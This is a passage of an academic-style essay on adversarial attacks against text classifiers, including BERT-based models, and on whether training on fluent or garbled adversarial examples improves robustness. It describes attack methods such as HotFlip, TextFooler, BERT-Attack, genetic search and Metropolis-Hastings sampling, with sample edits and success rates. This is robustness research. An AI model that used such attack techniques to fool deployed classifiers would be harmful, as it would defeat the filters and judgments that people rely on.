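# Adversarial training on unnatural text: does it make language classifiers more robust?

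## Adversarial examples in text and what "off the manifold" means

A text classifier assigns a label to a piece of writing, such as spam or not spam, a positive or negative film review, or sport or business news. Modern classifiers are neural networks trained on thousands of labelled examples, and they are highly accurate on ordinary text. But changing a few letters or swapping a word can make a classifier mislabel text it had labelled correctly, even when the edit wouldn't trouble a human reader. An adversarial example is an input edited so that the model gets it wrong, although its correct label has not changed. An attack is a procedure that searches for such edits.

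The usual remedy is adversarial training, which means training the classifier on adversarial examples with their correct labels. In text, many of these examples are misspelt, ungrammatical or just strange, which raises the question of whether a classifier learns anything useful from them. *Generating Fluent Adversarial Examples for Natural Languages* (2020) argues that it learns little from them and more from fluent ones. The argument is based on a picture of the decision boundary, the surface in input space where a classifier's answer changes from one label to another. "Unnatural" can mean several different things, so judging the claim requires some definitions.

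### One sentence, three kinds of edit

*Adversarial Example Generation with Syntactically Controlled Paraphrase Networks* (Iyyer, Wieting and colleagues, 2018) introduces a network that rewrites a sentence to fit a chosen grammatical template. The network turned a line from a film review, "there is no pleasure in watching a child suffer," into "in watching the child suffer, there is no pleasure." A sentiment classifier labelled the original correctly and the paraphrase wrongly. The new word order is a little stiff, but a person could well have written it.

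A character edit of the same line might read "there is no plaesure in watching a child suffer", and a synonym swap might read "there is no delight in observing a child suffer". These examples are invented, but both kinds of edit have fooled real classifiers. *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples* (Alzantot, Sharma and colleagues, 2018) starts with a review containing the words "terrible acting, terrible plot", which a classifier labeled negative with 78.0% confidence. With "horrific" in place of "terrible" and a few similar swaps, the classifier labeled it positive with 59.8% confidence. *HotFlip* (Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues, 2017) reports a character edit to a news article about Soweto, where changing "mood" to "mooP" changed the classifier's label from world news (57%) to science and technology (95%).

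### The attacks that recur

Attacks differ in how much access the attacker has to the model. In a white-box attack, the attacker uses the model's internals, including its gradients, which are the rates at which the model's error changes as the input changes. In a black-box attack, the attacker can only submit texts and see the scores.

HotFlip is a white-box attack that substitutes characters. It uses a single gradient computation to estimate how much each possible substitution would raise the model's error, then searches for a few substitutions that work well together.

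The other five are black-box. Four of them work in roughly the same way. They measure how much the model's score changes when a word is removed or blanked out, then edit the most influential words first. They differ mainly in where the edits come from.

- DeepWordBug, from Gao, Lanchantin and colleagues (2018), in *Black-box Generation of Adversarial Text Sequences to Evade Deep Learning Classifiers*, misspells the chosen words by swapping, replacing, deleting or inserting letters, so that "heart" becomes "herat".
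- PWWS, from Ren, Deng and colleagues (2019), in *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples through Probability Weighted Word Saliency*, takes synonyms from WordNet, a large lexical database. It orders the swaps by the damage each one does to the correct label's probability, weighted by the importance of the original word.
- TextFooler, from Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019), in *Is BERT Really Robust?*, draws up to fifty near-synonyms from a set of word embeddings (vectors that represent words). It keeps those with the same part of speech and rejects any swap that moves the meaning of the whole sentence too far, as a second network measures it.
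- BERT-Attack, from Li, Ma and colleagues (2020), in *BERT-ATTACK*, takes its replacements from BERT, a pretrained language model that predicts words from the text on both sides, so each candidate suits its context.

The genetic attack of Alzantot and colleagues keeps a population of 60 edited copies of a text and scores each by how close it brings the classifier to the wrong label. It then combines word swaps from the higher-scoring copies to make new ones, and repeats this for up to 20 generations.

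### Which edits are allowed

Every attack needs limits, because an attacker free to write anything could replace a bad review with a good one. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) sorts these limits into four constraints and illustrates them with the line "Shall I compare thee to a summer's day?"

Edits to Shakespeare's line "Shall I compare thee to a summer's day?" can illustrate all four constraints. Semantics requires the edit to preserve the meaning, so "a winter's day" fails. Grammaticality rules out "Shall I compares thee". Overlap limits how many characters may differ from the original, whatever the edited text means. Non-suspicion requires that a reader would not suspect tampering. "Am I gonna compare thee" is passable English and keeps the meaning, but readers would see that Shakespeare didn't write it. Not every attack is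 meant to meet all four constraints, since character attacks drop grammaticality and paraphrase attacks don't limit overlap. Whether an edit looks suspicious also depends on the setting, because a sentence that passes in a child's homework may stand out in an academic paper.

### Adversarial training as a min-max problem

The standard mathematical statement comes from work on images. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote the goal of training as

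$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\bigl[W_{\theta}(x,y)\bigr],\qquad \text{where}\quad W_{\theta}(x,y)=\max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)$$

Here $x$ is an input, $y$ its correct label, $\mathcal{D}$ the distribution the data come from, and $\theta$ the model's parameters. The loss $L$ is a number that grows as the model's output gets worse, and $\mathcal{S}$ is the set of allowed changes $\delta$. The maximum $W_{\theta}$ is the highest loss an attacker can cause on one input with an allowed change. The expectation averages this worst-case loss over the data, and the trainer chooses $\theta$ to minimize that average.

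An image is a grid of numbers, so $\delta$ can be added to it directly, but a number can't be added to a word. For text, $x+\delta$ means any version of $x$ that the allowed edits can produce, and the maximum runs over a finite but enormous list. If ten words in a review can each stay the same or take one of eight replacements, there are $9^{10}$ versions, about 3.5 billion. No one can check them all at every training step, so a practical attack only approximates the solution to the inner problem, often roughly.

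The worst edit in the formula depends on $\theta$, which changes throughout training, so adversarial examples become outdated. Ebrahimi and colleagues therefore made new ones at every iteration, against the current model. To make this fast enough, they applied all the letter changes at once after one gradient computation, which gives a weaker attack than the careful search they used for testing.

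Many text experiments use a simpler method. Experimenters attack a finished model, add the texts that fooled it to the training set once, and train again. Alzantot and colleagues added 1,000 such texts to 25,000 film reviews and retrained from scratch. The new model classified nearly all of the added texts correctly, but it was no harder to attack than the old one. They attributed this to the diversity of the edits their attack can find. On the min-max view, the method may also have failed because the 1,000 texts were worst cases for the old model, while the attacker could search for new ones against the retrained model. A thousand texts is also a small addition to 25,000. We therefore can't tell much from this failure alone about whether the texts were too unnatural to learn from.

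Both procedures are called "adversarial training". *A Survey of Adversarial Defences and Robustness in NLP* (Goyal, Doddapaneni and colleagues, 2022) lists data augmentation as one branch of it, alongside methods that use adversarial noise as a regulariser, which limits overfitting.

### The manifold of real language

A manifold is, roughly, a smooth surface of few dimensions inside a space with more. A sheet of paper, for example, is still a two-dimensional surface when it is bent in three-dimensional space. The idea applies to data because real data fill very little of the space available to them. A vocabulary of 30,000 words allows about $3.5\times10^{89}$ strings of twenty words, and almost none of them are sentences. A neural network represents a text as an embedding of perhaps several hundred numbers. Real sentences are supposed to occupy a thin region of the embedding space, with most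 points in the space corresponding to nothing anyone would write.

The word "manifold" is partly a metaphor when applied to text, because language is discrete and no sentence lies halfway between "a good film" and "a fine film". The manifold of real language is best understood as the small part of all possible inputs, or of a model's vector space, that real sentences occupy. An off-manifold example is an input outside that part.

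Zhao, Dua and Singh (2017), in *Generating Natural Adversarial Examples*, turned the idea into a procedure. They trained a generator $G$ that maps vectors of 100 numbers to sentences, and an inverter $I$ that maps a sentence back to such a vector. To attack a classifier $f$ on a sentence $x$, they looked for the nearest vector whose sentence changes the answer:

$$x^{*}=G(z^{*}),\qquad z^{*}=\arg\min_{z}\lVert z-I(x)\rVert \ \text{ subject to } f(G(z))\neq f(x)$$

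The generator produces every candidate, so the search stays on the manifold, or at least on the generator's approximation of it. One target task was textual entailment, where the classifier judges whether a second sentence follows from a first, contradicts it or does neither. In one example, the first sentence was about a man grilling. The search changed the second from "The man is walking his dog" to "The man is walking by the dog", and one classifier's answer changed from contradiction to entailment.

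They argued for natural examples mostly as a way to diagnose classifiers. A deployed classifier will rarely face the unnatural inputs that ordinary attacks produce, so its errors on them are weak evidence of how it behaves in use. That is plausible, but whether such inputs make poor training data is a separate question.

### Fluency, label preservation and distance

Discussions of "natural" adversarial examples tend to run together three properties that can come apart.

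Fluency is whether a text reads as though a person wrote it. Human judges can rate it, or researchers can estimate it from the probability a language model assigns to the text.

An edit preserves the label if the correct answer stays the same. Ebrahimi and colleagues gave a clear example of a fluent edit that doesn't: changing "good" to "bad" in "this was a good movie" reverses the label, so a classifier should change its answer. BERT-Attack is prone to this error because antonyms fit a context about as well as synonyms do. Li and colleagues filtered out antonyms for sentiment tasks but still reported that some replacements were antonyms or irrelevant words. Replacements from synonym lists can also change the label. PWWS replaced "funny" with "laughable" in a warm review of a cult film. The rest of the review still recommends the film, so the label probably stands, but in a one-line review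 the same swap could turn praise into mockery.

Paraphrases don't always preserve the original label either. When Iyyer and colleagues asked crowd workers to label adversarial paraphrases of film-review sentences, the workers' label matched the original for 77.1% of them. Some of the mismatches may reflect ordinary disagreement about sentiment, but others probably arose because the paraphrase changed the meaning, for example by dropping a clause or a negation.

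Adversarial training attaches the original label to the edited text, so if the edit changed the meaning, the training set contains a mislabeled example. When odd-looking texts fail to improve robustness in an experiment, the cause may be wrong labels rather than the texts' oddness.

Distance from real text in a model's vector space is harder to define, because it depends on the model as well as the text. Gao and colleagues pointed out that a word-based classifier has no entry for "herat" and gives it the same "unknown" vector as any other string outside its dictionary. A character-based classifier can place a misspelling near real words. When Ebrahimi and colleagues changed "local" to "loral", the nearest words in their model's space were "moral" and "coral". A reader would plainly see "loral" as an error, but its vector was still close to those of real words, even though it had moved far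 from that of "local". Conversely, a line of Elizabethan verse is fluent, but its vector may be far from those of the film reviews a classifier was trained on.

None of the four constraints of Morris and colleagues measures this distance. Grammaticality and non-suspicion concern fluency, and overlap is based on character counts. Preserving semantics is close to preserving the label, but not the same. If the task is to distinguish modern from early modern English, replacing "why" with "wherefore" keeps the meaning but changes the label. A study that calls its examples off-manifold therefore has to name the test it used, because tests based on a generator, a language model or nearest neighbours may give different results.

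### Clean accuracy and robust accuracy

Judging adversarial training requires measuring both clean accuracy, which is accuracy on unattacked test data, and robust accuracy, which is accuracy after a named attack has edited those data. Jin and colleagues tested BERT on one-sentence film reviews and measured 86.0% clean accuracy and 11.5% robust accuracy under the TextFooler attack. Many papers instead report the attack success rate, which is the share of correctly classified inputs that the attack turns into errors. Here it is $(86.0-11.5)/86.0$, or 86.6%.

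Clean error and the attack's success rate need not change together. Ebrahimi and colleagues started with a news classifier that had 8.27% clean error, and their attack, HotFlip, succeeded against it 98.16% of the time. Training on HotFlip examples lowered the clean error to 7.65% and the success rate to 69.32%. Training on random letter changes lowered the success rate only to 95.63% and raised the clean error slightly, to 8.60%. They tested the trained models only against letter substitutions, not against insertions, deletions or synonyms.

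That restriction is typical, so calling a model "robust" means little without saying which attack it withstood. A low value of Mądry and colleagues' formula guarantees safety only against changes inside $\mathcal{S}$. Iyyer and colleagues likewise warned that their retrained models had shown robustness only to the grammatical templates their system used.

An attack's name does not fully specify it. *TextAttack* (2020), a software framework for running such attacks, defines the genetic attack as a search method plus a list of limits, such as changing at most 20% of the words. The limits can matter more than the search. Morris and colleagues kept TextFooler's search but required closer similarity between the original and altered words and sentences, and added a grammar checker. The attack's success rate on short film reviews fell from 86.6% to 10.6% against an unchanged BERT model.

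Robustness gained by training on one attack sometimes holds against a different one, which we call "transfer" here. Jin et al. and Li et al. instead use "transferability" to mean that adversarial texts made against one model also fool another.

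## The argument for fluent examples and the experiment that came with it

Huangzhao Zhang, Hao Zhou, Ning Miao and Lei Li presented *Generating Fluent Adversarial Examples for Natural Languages* at a computational linguistics conference in July 2019. Most of the short paper describes a new attack that uses a language model to keep its edits fluent. The argument about training appears only in one drawing and its caption, and the experiments test only part of that argument.

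### The argument

The drawing has two panels, one for training on fluent examples and one for training on unfluent ones. Each panel shows some training sentences, the adversarial examples made from them, and the decision boundary before and after training.

1. Unfluent adversarial examples lie off the manifold of real sentences.
2. A classifier can fit such examples by moving its decision boundary only in the region off the manifold.
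3. Training on them therefore hardly changes how the classifier labels real sentences.

A fluent example lies on the manifold, so if a classifier gets it wrong, the boundary is in the wrong place among real sentences, and training has to move that part of it. Zhang and colleagues conclude that fluent examples "may be more effective than unfluent ones".

The first premise infers where a text's vector lies from how the text reads, but text that reads unnaturally can still have a vector close to those of real text. In one character-based model, for instance, the misspelling "loral" stayed close to real words. The second premise is only about what a classifier can do. Training adjusts parameters that the network uses for every input, and it isn't restricted to the smallest change that fits the new examples. A step that corrects the answer on a garbled sentence may therefore also change the answers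 on ordinary ones, depending on the geometry of the data and on the model.

The argument for fluent examples has a gap, because a fluent sentence can still be unlike anything in the test set. Such a sentence is on the manifold of real language in the broad sense, but moving the boundary near it would do little for clean accuracy. The argument works best if the fluent examples also resemble the texts that the classifier will have to label.

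### Four predictions

If the argument is right, four things should happen when someone trains a classifier on adversarial examples and then tests it.

- After training on unfluent examples, clean accuracy should hardly change.
- Those examples should also give little protection against fluent attacks, which look for errors in a region where the boundary has stayed put.
- They should give good protection against similar unnatural attacks, because the boundary has moved in the region where those attacks find their edits.
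- Fluent examples should bring larger gains, both in clean accuracy and in robustness to fluent attacks.

If the argument is right, training on unnatural examples should neither help nor harm accuracy on real sentences. A fall in clean accuracy after training on garbled text would therefore count against the argument about as much as a rise, since either would mean the boundary had moved among real sentences. There was already some weak evidence of a rise. Training on HotFlip's letter changes had slightly lowered the news classifier's clean error, and Zhao and colleagues accepted that training on ordinary, unnatural adversarial examples can have a regularizing benefit.

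The prediction about similar attacks helps distinguish the off-manifold argument from more ordinary explanations. If a classifier trains on unnatural examples and gains no protection even against the attack that made them, it may have seen too few examples or memorized them, and their position relative to the manifold may be irrelevant. The retraining by Alzantot and colleagues failed in this way, so it doesn't particularly support the off-manifold argument.

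### How the Metropolis-Hastings attack works

Testing the prediction about fluent examples requires an attack that produces them. Zhang and colleagues built one, which they called MHA, using the Metropolis-Hastings algorithm, a method from the 1950s for sampling from a distribution with too many possible outcomes to list.

Three of the four had already used the algorithm to write sentences. In *CGMH* (Miao, Zhou and colleagues, 2018), a program starts from a sentence, picks a word, and proposes to replace it, delete it or insert another word there. It then accepts or rejects the proposal and repeats the process. In one run, the program turned "what movie do you like most" into "which movie do you think is the best" in six edits. The first three changed "what" to "which", deleted "most" and inserted "best".

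The program decides by comparing the new sentence $x'$ with the current one $x$. Let $\pi(x)$ be the target distribution, which gives high probability to the kind of sentence the user wants, and let $g(x'\mid x)$ be the probability of proposing $x'$ when the current sentence is $x$. The probability of accepting the proposal is

$$\alpha(x'\mid x)=\min\left\{1,\ \frac{\pi(x')\,g(x\mid x')}{\pi(x)\,g(x'\mid x)}\right\}$$

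If the program is equally likely to propose the edit and its reversal, the $g$ terms cancel. It then always accepts an edit that makes the sentence more probable under $\pi$ and sometimes accepts one that makes it less probable, which helps it move on from a sentence that no single edit would improve. Any constant factor in $\pi$ also cancels, because $\pi$ appears in both the numerator and the denominator. The user can therefore define $\pi$ by a score without summing that score over all possible sentences.

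For an attack, Zhang and colleagues chose the target

$$\pi(x\mid\tilde y)\ \propto\ \mathrm{LM}(x)\cdot C(\tilde y\mid x)$$

where $\mathrm{LM}(x)$ is the probability that a language model gives the sentence and $C(\tilde y\mid x)$ is the probability that the classifier gives to a wrong label $\tilde y$. The first factor favors fluent sentences and the second favors sentences that fool the classifier. Suppose an edit makes a sentence half as probable but raises the wrong label's probability from 0.1 to 0.3. With the $g$ terms cancelled, the ratio is $0.5\times 3=1.5$, so the basic rule accepts the edit. If the wrong label's probability had stayed at 0.1, the ratio would have been 0.5, and the rule would have accepted the edit half the time.

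This target has no term for staying close to the original sentence. When Miao and colleagues used the same algorithm to write paraphrases, they multiplied the language model's probability by a score for how well the new sentence matched the old one. MHA replaces that score with the classifier's error. The attack starts from the original sentence and makes a limited number of edits, so in practice the result stays close to the original, but it can still replace a word with an unrelated one that fits the sentence.

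MHA has two versions. The black-box version, b-MHA, moves through the sentence word by word and can replace, insert or delete words. Scoring every word in the vocabulary as a possible replacement would take thousands of calls to the classifier, so b-MHA first makes a shortlist of 30 words. These are words to which a forward language model assigns high probability given the preceding words, and a backward language model does so given the following ones. The white-box version, w-MHA, also uses the classifier's gradient to make the shortlist, favoring words whose embeddings lie in a direction that should make the wrong label more probable. It only replaces words, because there is no straightforward gradient for an insertion or a deletion.

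The attack makes at most 200 proposals per text and stops as soon as the classifier's answer changes. It also rejects outright any proposal that cuts the sentence's probability to less than 0.8 of its current value, or the wrong label's probability to less than 0.9. The edit in the example above would be rejected because it halves the sentence's probability. These shortcuts make MHA a guided random search, and the texts it returns don't follow $\pi$ exactly. This hardly matters for making training data, as long as the texts are fluent and keep their labels.

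In *Reversible Jump Attack to Textual Classifiers with Modification Reduction*, Ni, Sun and Liu (2024) objected to the white-box version because real attackers don't have a model's gradients. The objection is fair for attacks on someone else's system, but someone training a classifier has full access to it.

### How fluent were the texts?

Zhang and colleagues compared MHA with the genetic attack on two tasks. The first was labeling IMDB film reviews as positive or negative, on which a small recurrent network reached 83.1% clean accuracy. The second was textual entailment on SNLI, a large set of short sentence pairs written by people, on which a different network reached 81.1%. They attacked 1,000 correctly classified reviews and 500 correctly classified pairs.

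On the reviews, the genetic attack and b-MHA each succeeded 98.7% of the time, and w-MHA succeeded 99.9% of the time. On SNLI, the genetic attack succeeded 76.8% of the time, b-MHA 86.6% and w-MHA 88.6%. MHA also needed fewer calls to the classifier. On the reviews, w-MHA averaged about 748 calls, roughly half the genetic attack's 1,428.

They measured fluency by perplexity, computed with the language model GPT-2. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely words at each position under the model, so a lower figure means more predictable text. On SNLI the genetic attack's texts had a perplexity of 834.1, against 358.8 for b-MHA and 332.4 for w-MHA. On IMDB the figures were much closer, at 421.1, 385.6 and 375.3 in the same order. MHA picks its texts by their probability under one language model, so it isn't surprising that they are also probable under another.

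Human readers ranked the w-MHA examples least fluent on average, even though those examples had the lowest perplexity under GPT-2. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the influence of the gradient on the shortlist. Three volunteers ranked 20 sets of SNLI examples from 1 (most fluent) to 3 (least fluent), and the mean ranks were 1.80 for b-MHA, 1.93 for the genetic attack and 2.03 for w-MHA. The sample is tiny, and if each volunteer ranked all 20 sets, the gap between w-MHA and the genetic attack comes to about six places over sixty rankings. That is too little to establish that w-MHA's examples are less fluent than the genetic attack's, but the ranking gives no support to the view that they are more fluent.

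The genetic attack is also an odd choice to represent unfluent text. Alzantot and colleagues gave it a fluency filter, which takes the eight nearest synonyms of a word and keeps the four with the highest language-model probability in context. Its texts contain grammatical errors, such as "empties trash cans are sitting on a beach", but they are much more fluent than randomly misspelled text. The experiment therefore compares two attacks that are both designed to produce fluent text and differ in how well they do it.

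A later comparison by Ni and colleagues casts more doubt on which attack produces more fluent text. They ran both attacks on classifiers from the BERT family and measured perplexity with GPT-2. MHA's texts had higher perplexity than the genetic attack's on three of four datasets (e.g. 223 against 132 on news articles), and MHA also added more grammatical errors on those three. On the fourth, IMDB, MHA's perplexity was lower, at 160 against 211. One of MHA's failed attempts changed "a wonderful new friend" to "a wonderful newly friend". The classifiers and settings differed from those of 2019, so these results don't overturn the original measurements, but they do suggest that MHA's advantage in fluency depends on the setting.

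### Robustness on film reviews

To test robustness, Zhang and colleagues added adversarial examples from one attack to the IMDB training set, trained a new classifier from scratch, and ran all three attacks against it. This was a better design than most at the time. As *Towards Improving Adversarial Training of NLP Models* (2021) points out, most studies had tested a retrained classifier only against the attack that supplied its training examples, and a gain against that attack is unsurprising.

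The attack success rates, in percent, were as follows.

| Training | Genetic attack | b-MHA | w-MHA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training only | 98.7 | 98.7 | 99.9 |
| With genetic examples | 93.8 | 99.6 | 100.0 |
| With b-MHA examples | 93.0 | 95.7 | 99.7 |
| With w-MHA examples | 92.4 | 97.5 | 100.0 |

Every kind of training made the genetic attack a little less successful. The two sets of MHA examples lowered its success rate by 0.8 and 1.4 percentage points more than its own examples did. These differences are too small to show that MHA examples work better against it. If the retest again used 1,000 reviews, chance alone would produce differences of about a point between two equally robust classifiers. Training a network from different random starting points can add further variation.

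Training on genetic examples gave no protection against b-MHA, whose success rate rose slightly, to 99.6%. Training on w-MHA examples lowered the rate to 97.5%, and training on b-MHA's own examples lowered it to 95.7%. So robustness transferred from MHA to the genetic attack but not the other way. The argument predicts this asymmetry if MHA's texts are the fluent ones, and the asymmetry is the paper's best evidence for the argument. The differences in this column are also large enough that they are unlikely to be due to chance in the choice of reviews.

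But fluency isn't the only difference between the attacks. Alzantot and colleagues barred the genetic attack from replacing common articles and prepositions. MHA has no such restriction, and it often edits prepositions, pronouns and punctuation. Genetic training examples would contain no edits to many of those small words, so b-MHA could still attack a classifier trained on them by editing those words. MHA examples would include those edits as well as replacements of nouns and verbs. The asymmetry could therefore come entirely from the range of edits each attack makes. Separating the two explanations would require an experiment that holds the permitted edits fixed and varies only fluency.

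The perplexities are a further reason for doubt. On IMDB, where this test took place, the MHA texts had only 8 to 11% lower perplexity than the genetic ones. A difference that small could separate examples on the manifold from those off it only if the manifold's boundary happened to fall within that narrow range.

Two other results in the table fit the argument badly. Training on unnatural examples should protect well against the attack that produced them, yet the genetic attack still succeeded 93.8% of the time after training on its own examples. And w-MHA succeeded at least 99.7% of the time against every classifier, including the one trained on w-MHA examples. The likely reason is that the added examples were made to fool the original classifier, while the attacker could search for new ones that fool the retrained classifier. This problem affects fluent and unfluent examples alike, and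 it probably hides much of any effect fluency has here. Even the best result for the defender, w-MHA training against the genetic attack, stopped the attack on only about one in thirteen correctly classified reviews.

### Accuracy on sentence pairs

Zhang and colleagues tested clean accuracy on the other task. They took training sets of three sizes from SNLI, added 250 adversarial examples to each, and trained new classifiers. The classifiers' clean accuracy, in percent, was as follows:

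| Training | 10,000 pairs | 30,000 pairs | 100,000 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training only | 58.9 | 65.8 | 73.0 |
| With genetic examples | 58.8 | 66.1 | 73.6 |
| With w-MHA examples | 60.0 | 66.9 | 73.5 |

With 10,000 pairs, the genetic examples made almost no difference and the w-MHA examples raised accuracy by 1.1 points. With 30,000 pairs, the genetic examples raised it by 0.3 points and the w-MHA examples by 1.1. These results fit the argument. With 100,000 pairs, though, the genetic examples did marginally better, raising accuracy by 0.6 points against 0.5 for w-MHA. Zhang and colleagues report that w-MHA's improvement was statistically significant at all three sizes.

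Extra data alone probably doesn't explain the gain from adding 250 w-MHA examples to the smallest training set. In the table, going from 10,000 to 30,000 ordinary pairs raised accuracy by 6.9 points. At that rate, 250 more ordinary pairs would add only about 0.1 or 0.2 points, which is less than the w-MHA examples added.

By the same arithmetic, the results at 100,000 pairs look suspicious. The 250 added texts were one in 400 of the training data, and a gain of half a point is about what one would expect from 8,000 or 9,000 more ordinary pairs. Adversarial examples may help that much, but then the genetic ones do too, which contradicts the prediction that they should not change clean accuracy. Alternatively, accuracy may vary by around half a point between training runs. In that case the gains of 1.1 points are less certain than their p-values imply, unless the significance test took repeated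 runs into account.

With the smaller training sets, w-MHA's SNLI texts raised accuracy most, although the volunteers had ranked them the least fluent of the three. This supports the argument if fluency is measured by GPT-2's perplexity, but it is mild evidence against the argument if fluency is judged by the volunteers. Training on b-MHA's texts, which the volunteers liked best, would have been the obvious way to settle this, but the accuracy results don't include b-MHA.

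The two tests used different tasks, so they also can't show whether one set of examples improved both kinds of accuracy. Zhang and colleagues did not report clean accuracy for the retrained film-review classifiers or attack success rates for the retrained SNLI classifiers.

### Edits that changed the meaning

The missing similarity term in MHA's target also weakens the accuracy results. One SNLI pair has the premise "a man is holding a microphone in front of his mouth" and the hypothesis "a male has a device near his mouth". The classifier correctly labeled this pair as entailment. MHA changed the hypothesis to "a man has a device near his car" in the black-box version and "near his home" in the white-box version, and the classifier changed its label to neutral. Neutral is correct for both new hypotheses, since the premise doesn't mention a car or a home. These texts are fluent, but they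 aren't adversarial examples, because the edit changed the correct label along with the classifier's.

In another pair, a man hovers above the floor of a laundry room. The original hypothesis, that he "appears to be suspended in midair", became "appears to be suspended in 2007". The language model evidently rated a year as likely enough after "in", though few readers would call the sentence natural. For the same hypothesis, the genetic attack produced "the man emerge to be suspended in midair", which is ungrammatical but safer to train on because it keeps the original meaning.

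With its original label, the microphone pair would teach the classifier that a man with a microphone at his mouth has a device near his car. Zhang and colleagues checked labels only on film reviews. The same number of volunteers read 40 reviews edited by each attack, and judging by their labels, nearly all were real adversarial examples: 98.3% for the genetic attack, 99.2% for b-MHA and 96.7% for w-MHA. On that task, however, MHA could not change sentiment words such as "great" or negations such as "not", which protects the label well. The SNLI attack had no comparable protection. It is unknown how many of the 250 added SNLI texts had wrong labels, or how large the gain from w-MHA would have been without them.

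Zhang and colleagues acknowledged much of this. They wrote that replacing nouns and verbs without limits hurts the attack on tasks like SNLI, and proposed either limiting the distance between the embeddings of a substitute and the original word or including that distance in the score for the shortlist. They also noted that stopping as soon as the answer changes can leave a sentence incomplete, and suggested making the attack finish the sentence first. Such a limit on embedding distance would make MHA more like the genetic attack, which already has one. It would probably preserve more labels, but it would also leave fewer words from which to select a fluent one with the language model.

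## When the geometry holds: a worked example and results from images

Zhang and colleagues made their argument with a drawing, which does not show how much a classifier can change off the manifold without also changing on it. A two-coordinate example makes this easy to work out.

### Two coordinates and two kinds of error

Suppose a model represents each text by two numbers, $x_1$ and $x_2$. Every real sentence has $x_2=0$, so the manifold is the horizontal axis, while garbled text can have any value of $x_2$. The classifier computes

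$$f(x_1,x_2)=x_1+b+c\,x_2$$

and labels a text positive when $f$ is above zero. Training can change $b$ and $c$, which start at $b=0$ and $c=1$. On the horizontal axis the decision boundary is at $x_1=0$, so real sentences to the right of that point get a positive label.

An attacker garbles a positive sentence at $(1,0)$ and produces a text at $(1,-2)$, whose correct label is still positive. Its score is $1+0-2=-1$, so the classifier mislabels it. Lowering $c$ to 0 raises the score to 1 and corrects the error. The scores of real sentences stay the same, because $c$ multiplies a coordinate that is zero for all of them.

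A real sentence at $(-0.2,0)$ whose correct label is also positive has a score of $-0.2$ whatever the value of $c$. Only raising $b$ above 0.2 corrects it, and this moves the boundary for real sentences from $x_1=0$ to just beyond $x_1=-0.2$. All real sentences in between are then classified as positive instead of negative, so clean accuracy rises if most of them are truly positive.

In this example the off-manifold argument is exactly right if training on the garbled text changes only $c$. But gradient descent, the usual training method, changes each parameter in proportion to its effect on the score. At $(1,-2)$, raising $b$ by 1 raises the score by 1, and raising $c$ by 1 lowers it by 2. Training on this text alone therefore lowers $c$ by twice as much as it raises $b$. The score reaches zero when $b=0.2$ and $c=0.6$, and by then the boundary for real sentences has moved to $x_1=-0.2$.

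Ordinary sentences in the training set would correct this by pulling $b$ back towards its old value, and $c$ would fall further to compensate. The separation therefore depends on the training mix as well as the geometry, and it should hold best when the ordinary data include many sentences near the boundary.

The example also shows how an attacker can find new errors after a single round of retraining. Any $c$ below 0.5 classifies the text at $(1,-2)$ correctly, but if training stops at $c=0.4$, the attacker can garble the sentence a little more to reach $(1,-3)$, where the score is $-0.2$. Only $c=0$ prevents every change in $x_2$ from affecting the classifier.

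### When real sentences use both coordinates

The separation disappears if real sentences vary along $x_2$ as well. Suppose they lie on the sloping line $x_2=0.5\,x_1$ and the classifier starts with $b=0.2$ and $c=1$. The garbled text at $(1,-2)$ is still off the manifold, since a real sentence with $x_1=1$ would have $x_2=0.5$. The classifier still gets it wrong, with a score of $-0.8$, and lowering $c$ to 0 still corrects it. But the score of a real sentence is now $x_1+0.2+0.5\,c\,x_1$, which is zero at

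$$x_1=\frac{-0.2}{1+0.5\,c}$$

Lowering $c$ from 1 to 0 moves this point from $-0.133$ to $-0.2$, and real sentences between the two values change from negative to positive. These changes are all corrections if the true boundary is at $-0.25$, but all new errors if it is at 0. Training on garbled text can therefore raise or lower clean accuracy, depending on where the classifier was already wrong.

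The harm from a label error depends on whether the example lies on the manifold. Suppose the edit that produced $(1,-2)$ reversed the meaning, so the correct label is now negative, but the training set keeps the old positive label. The classifier was right about this text, and training makes it wrong. In the flat version of the example, where real sentences have $x_2=0$, lowering $c$ doesn't change the prediction for any real sentence, so clean accuracy stays the same. But if a fluent text at $(-0.2,0)$ is truly negative and carries a positive label, fitting it means raising $b$, which mislabels the real negative sentences between $-0.2$ and 0. Lying on the manifold is supposed to make fluent examples more useful, but it also makes their label errors more harmful, so an experimenter who uses them has more reason to check the labels.

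### Boundary tilting

A large $c$ brings the boundary close to real sentences without changing any of their labels. In the flat example with $b=0$, the distance from the sentence at $(1,0)$ to the boundary is $1/\sqrt{1+c^2}$, which is 0.71 when $c=1$ and 0.10 when $c=10$. When $c$ is large, the shortest path across the boundary is almost perpendicular to the manifold, a direction in which real sentences do not vary.

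Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, analysed this mechanism for linear classifiers in any number of dimensions. They proved that if the data have no variance along some direction, tilting the boundary along that direction changes no classifications at any angle short of 90 degrees, but can bring adversarial examples arbitrarily close to the data. If the variance is small but not zero, few classifications change. In one calculation, where the variance along the tilt direction is a millionth of the variance across it, tilting the boundary from 9 to 81 degrees relabels 0.2% of the points.

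Training can leave the boundary tilted. In the flat example, $c$ does not affect the scores of ordinary sentences, so those sentences have no influence on it during training. It keeps its initial value unless a penalty on large weights shrinks it.

Tanay and Griffin found that overfitting is another cause. They made two classes of images, one with a black right half and one with a white right half, and filled the left halves with random noise. They then replaced 5% of the images with pure noise, which no rule can classify reliably. A linear classifier with suitable regularisation pointed within about 3 degrees of the direction that joins the two class averages. Without regularisation, it fitted every training image, including the noise, by tilting about 87 degrees away from that direction.

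On handwritten 3s and 7s, the classifier made the fewest test errors at an intermediate level of regularisation, where it used each direction roughly in proportion to the data's variance along it. Removing all the tilt would therefore have reduced accuracy.

*Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability* (2019) conjectures that adversarial training removes tilt along low-variance directions. In the worked example, this means lowering $c$. Once $c$ is zero, the shortest way across the boundary is along $x_1$, so an attacker has to change the text in the way real sentences differ from one another.

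### Images with a known manifold

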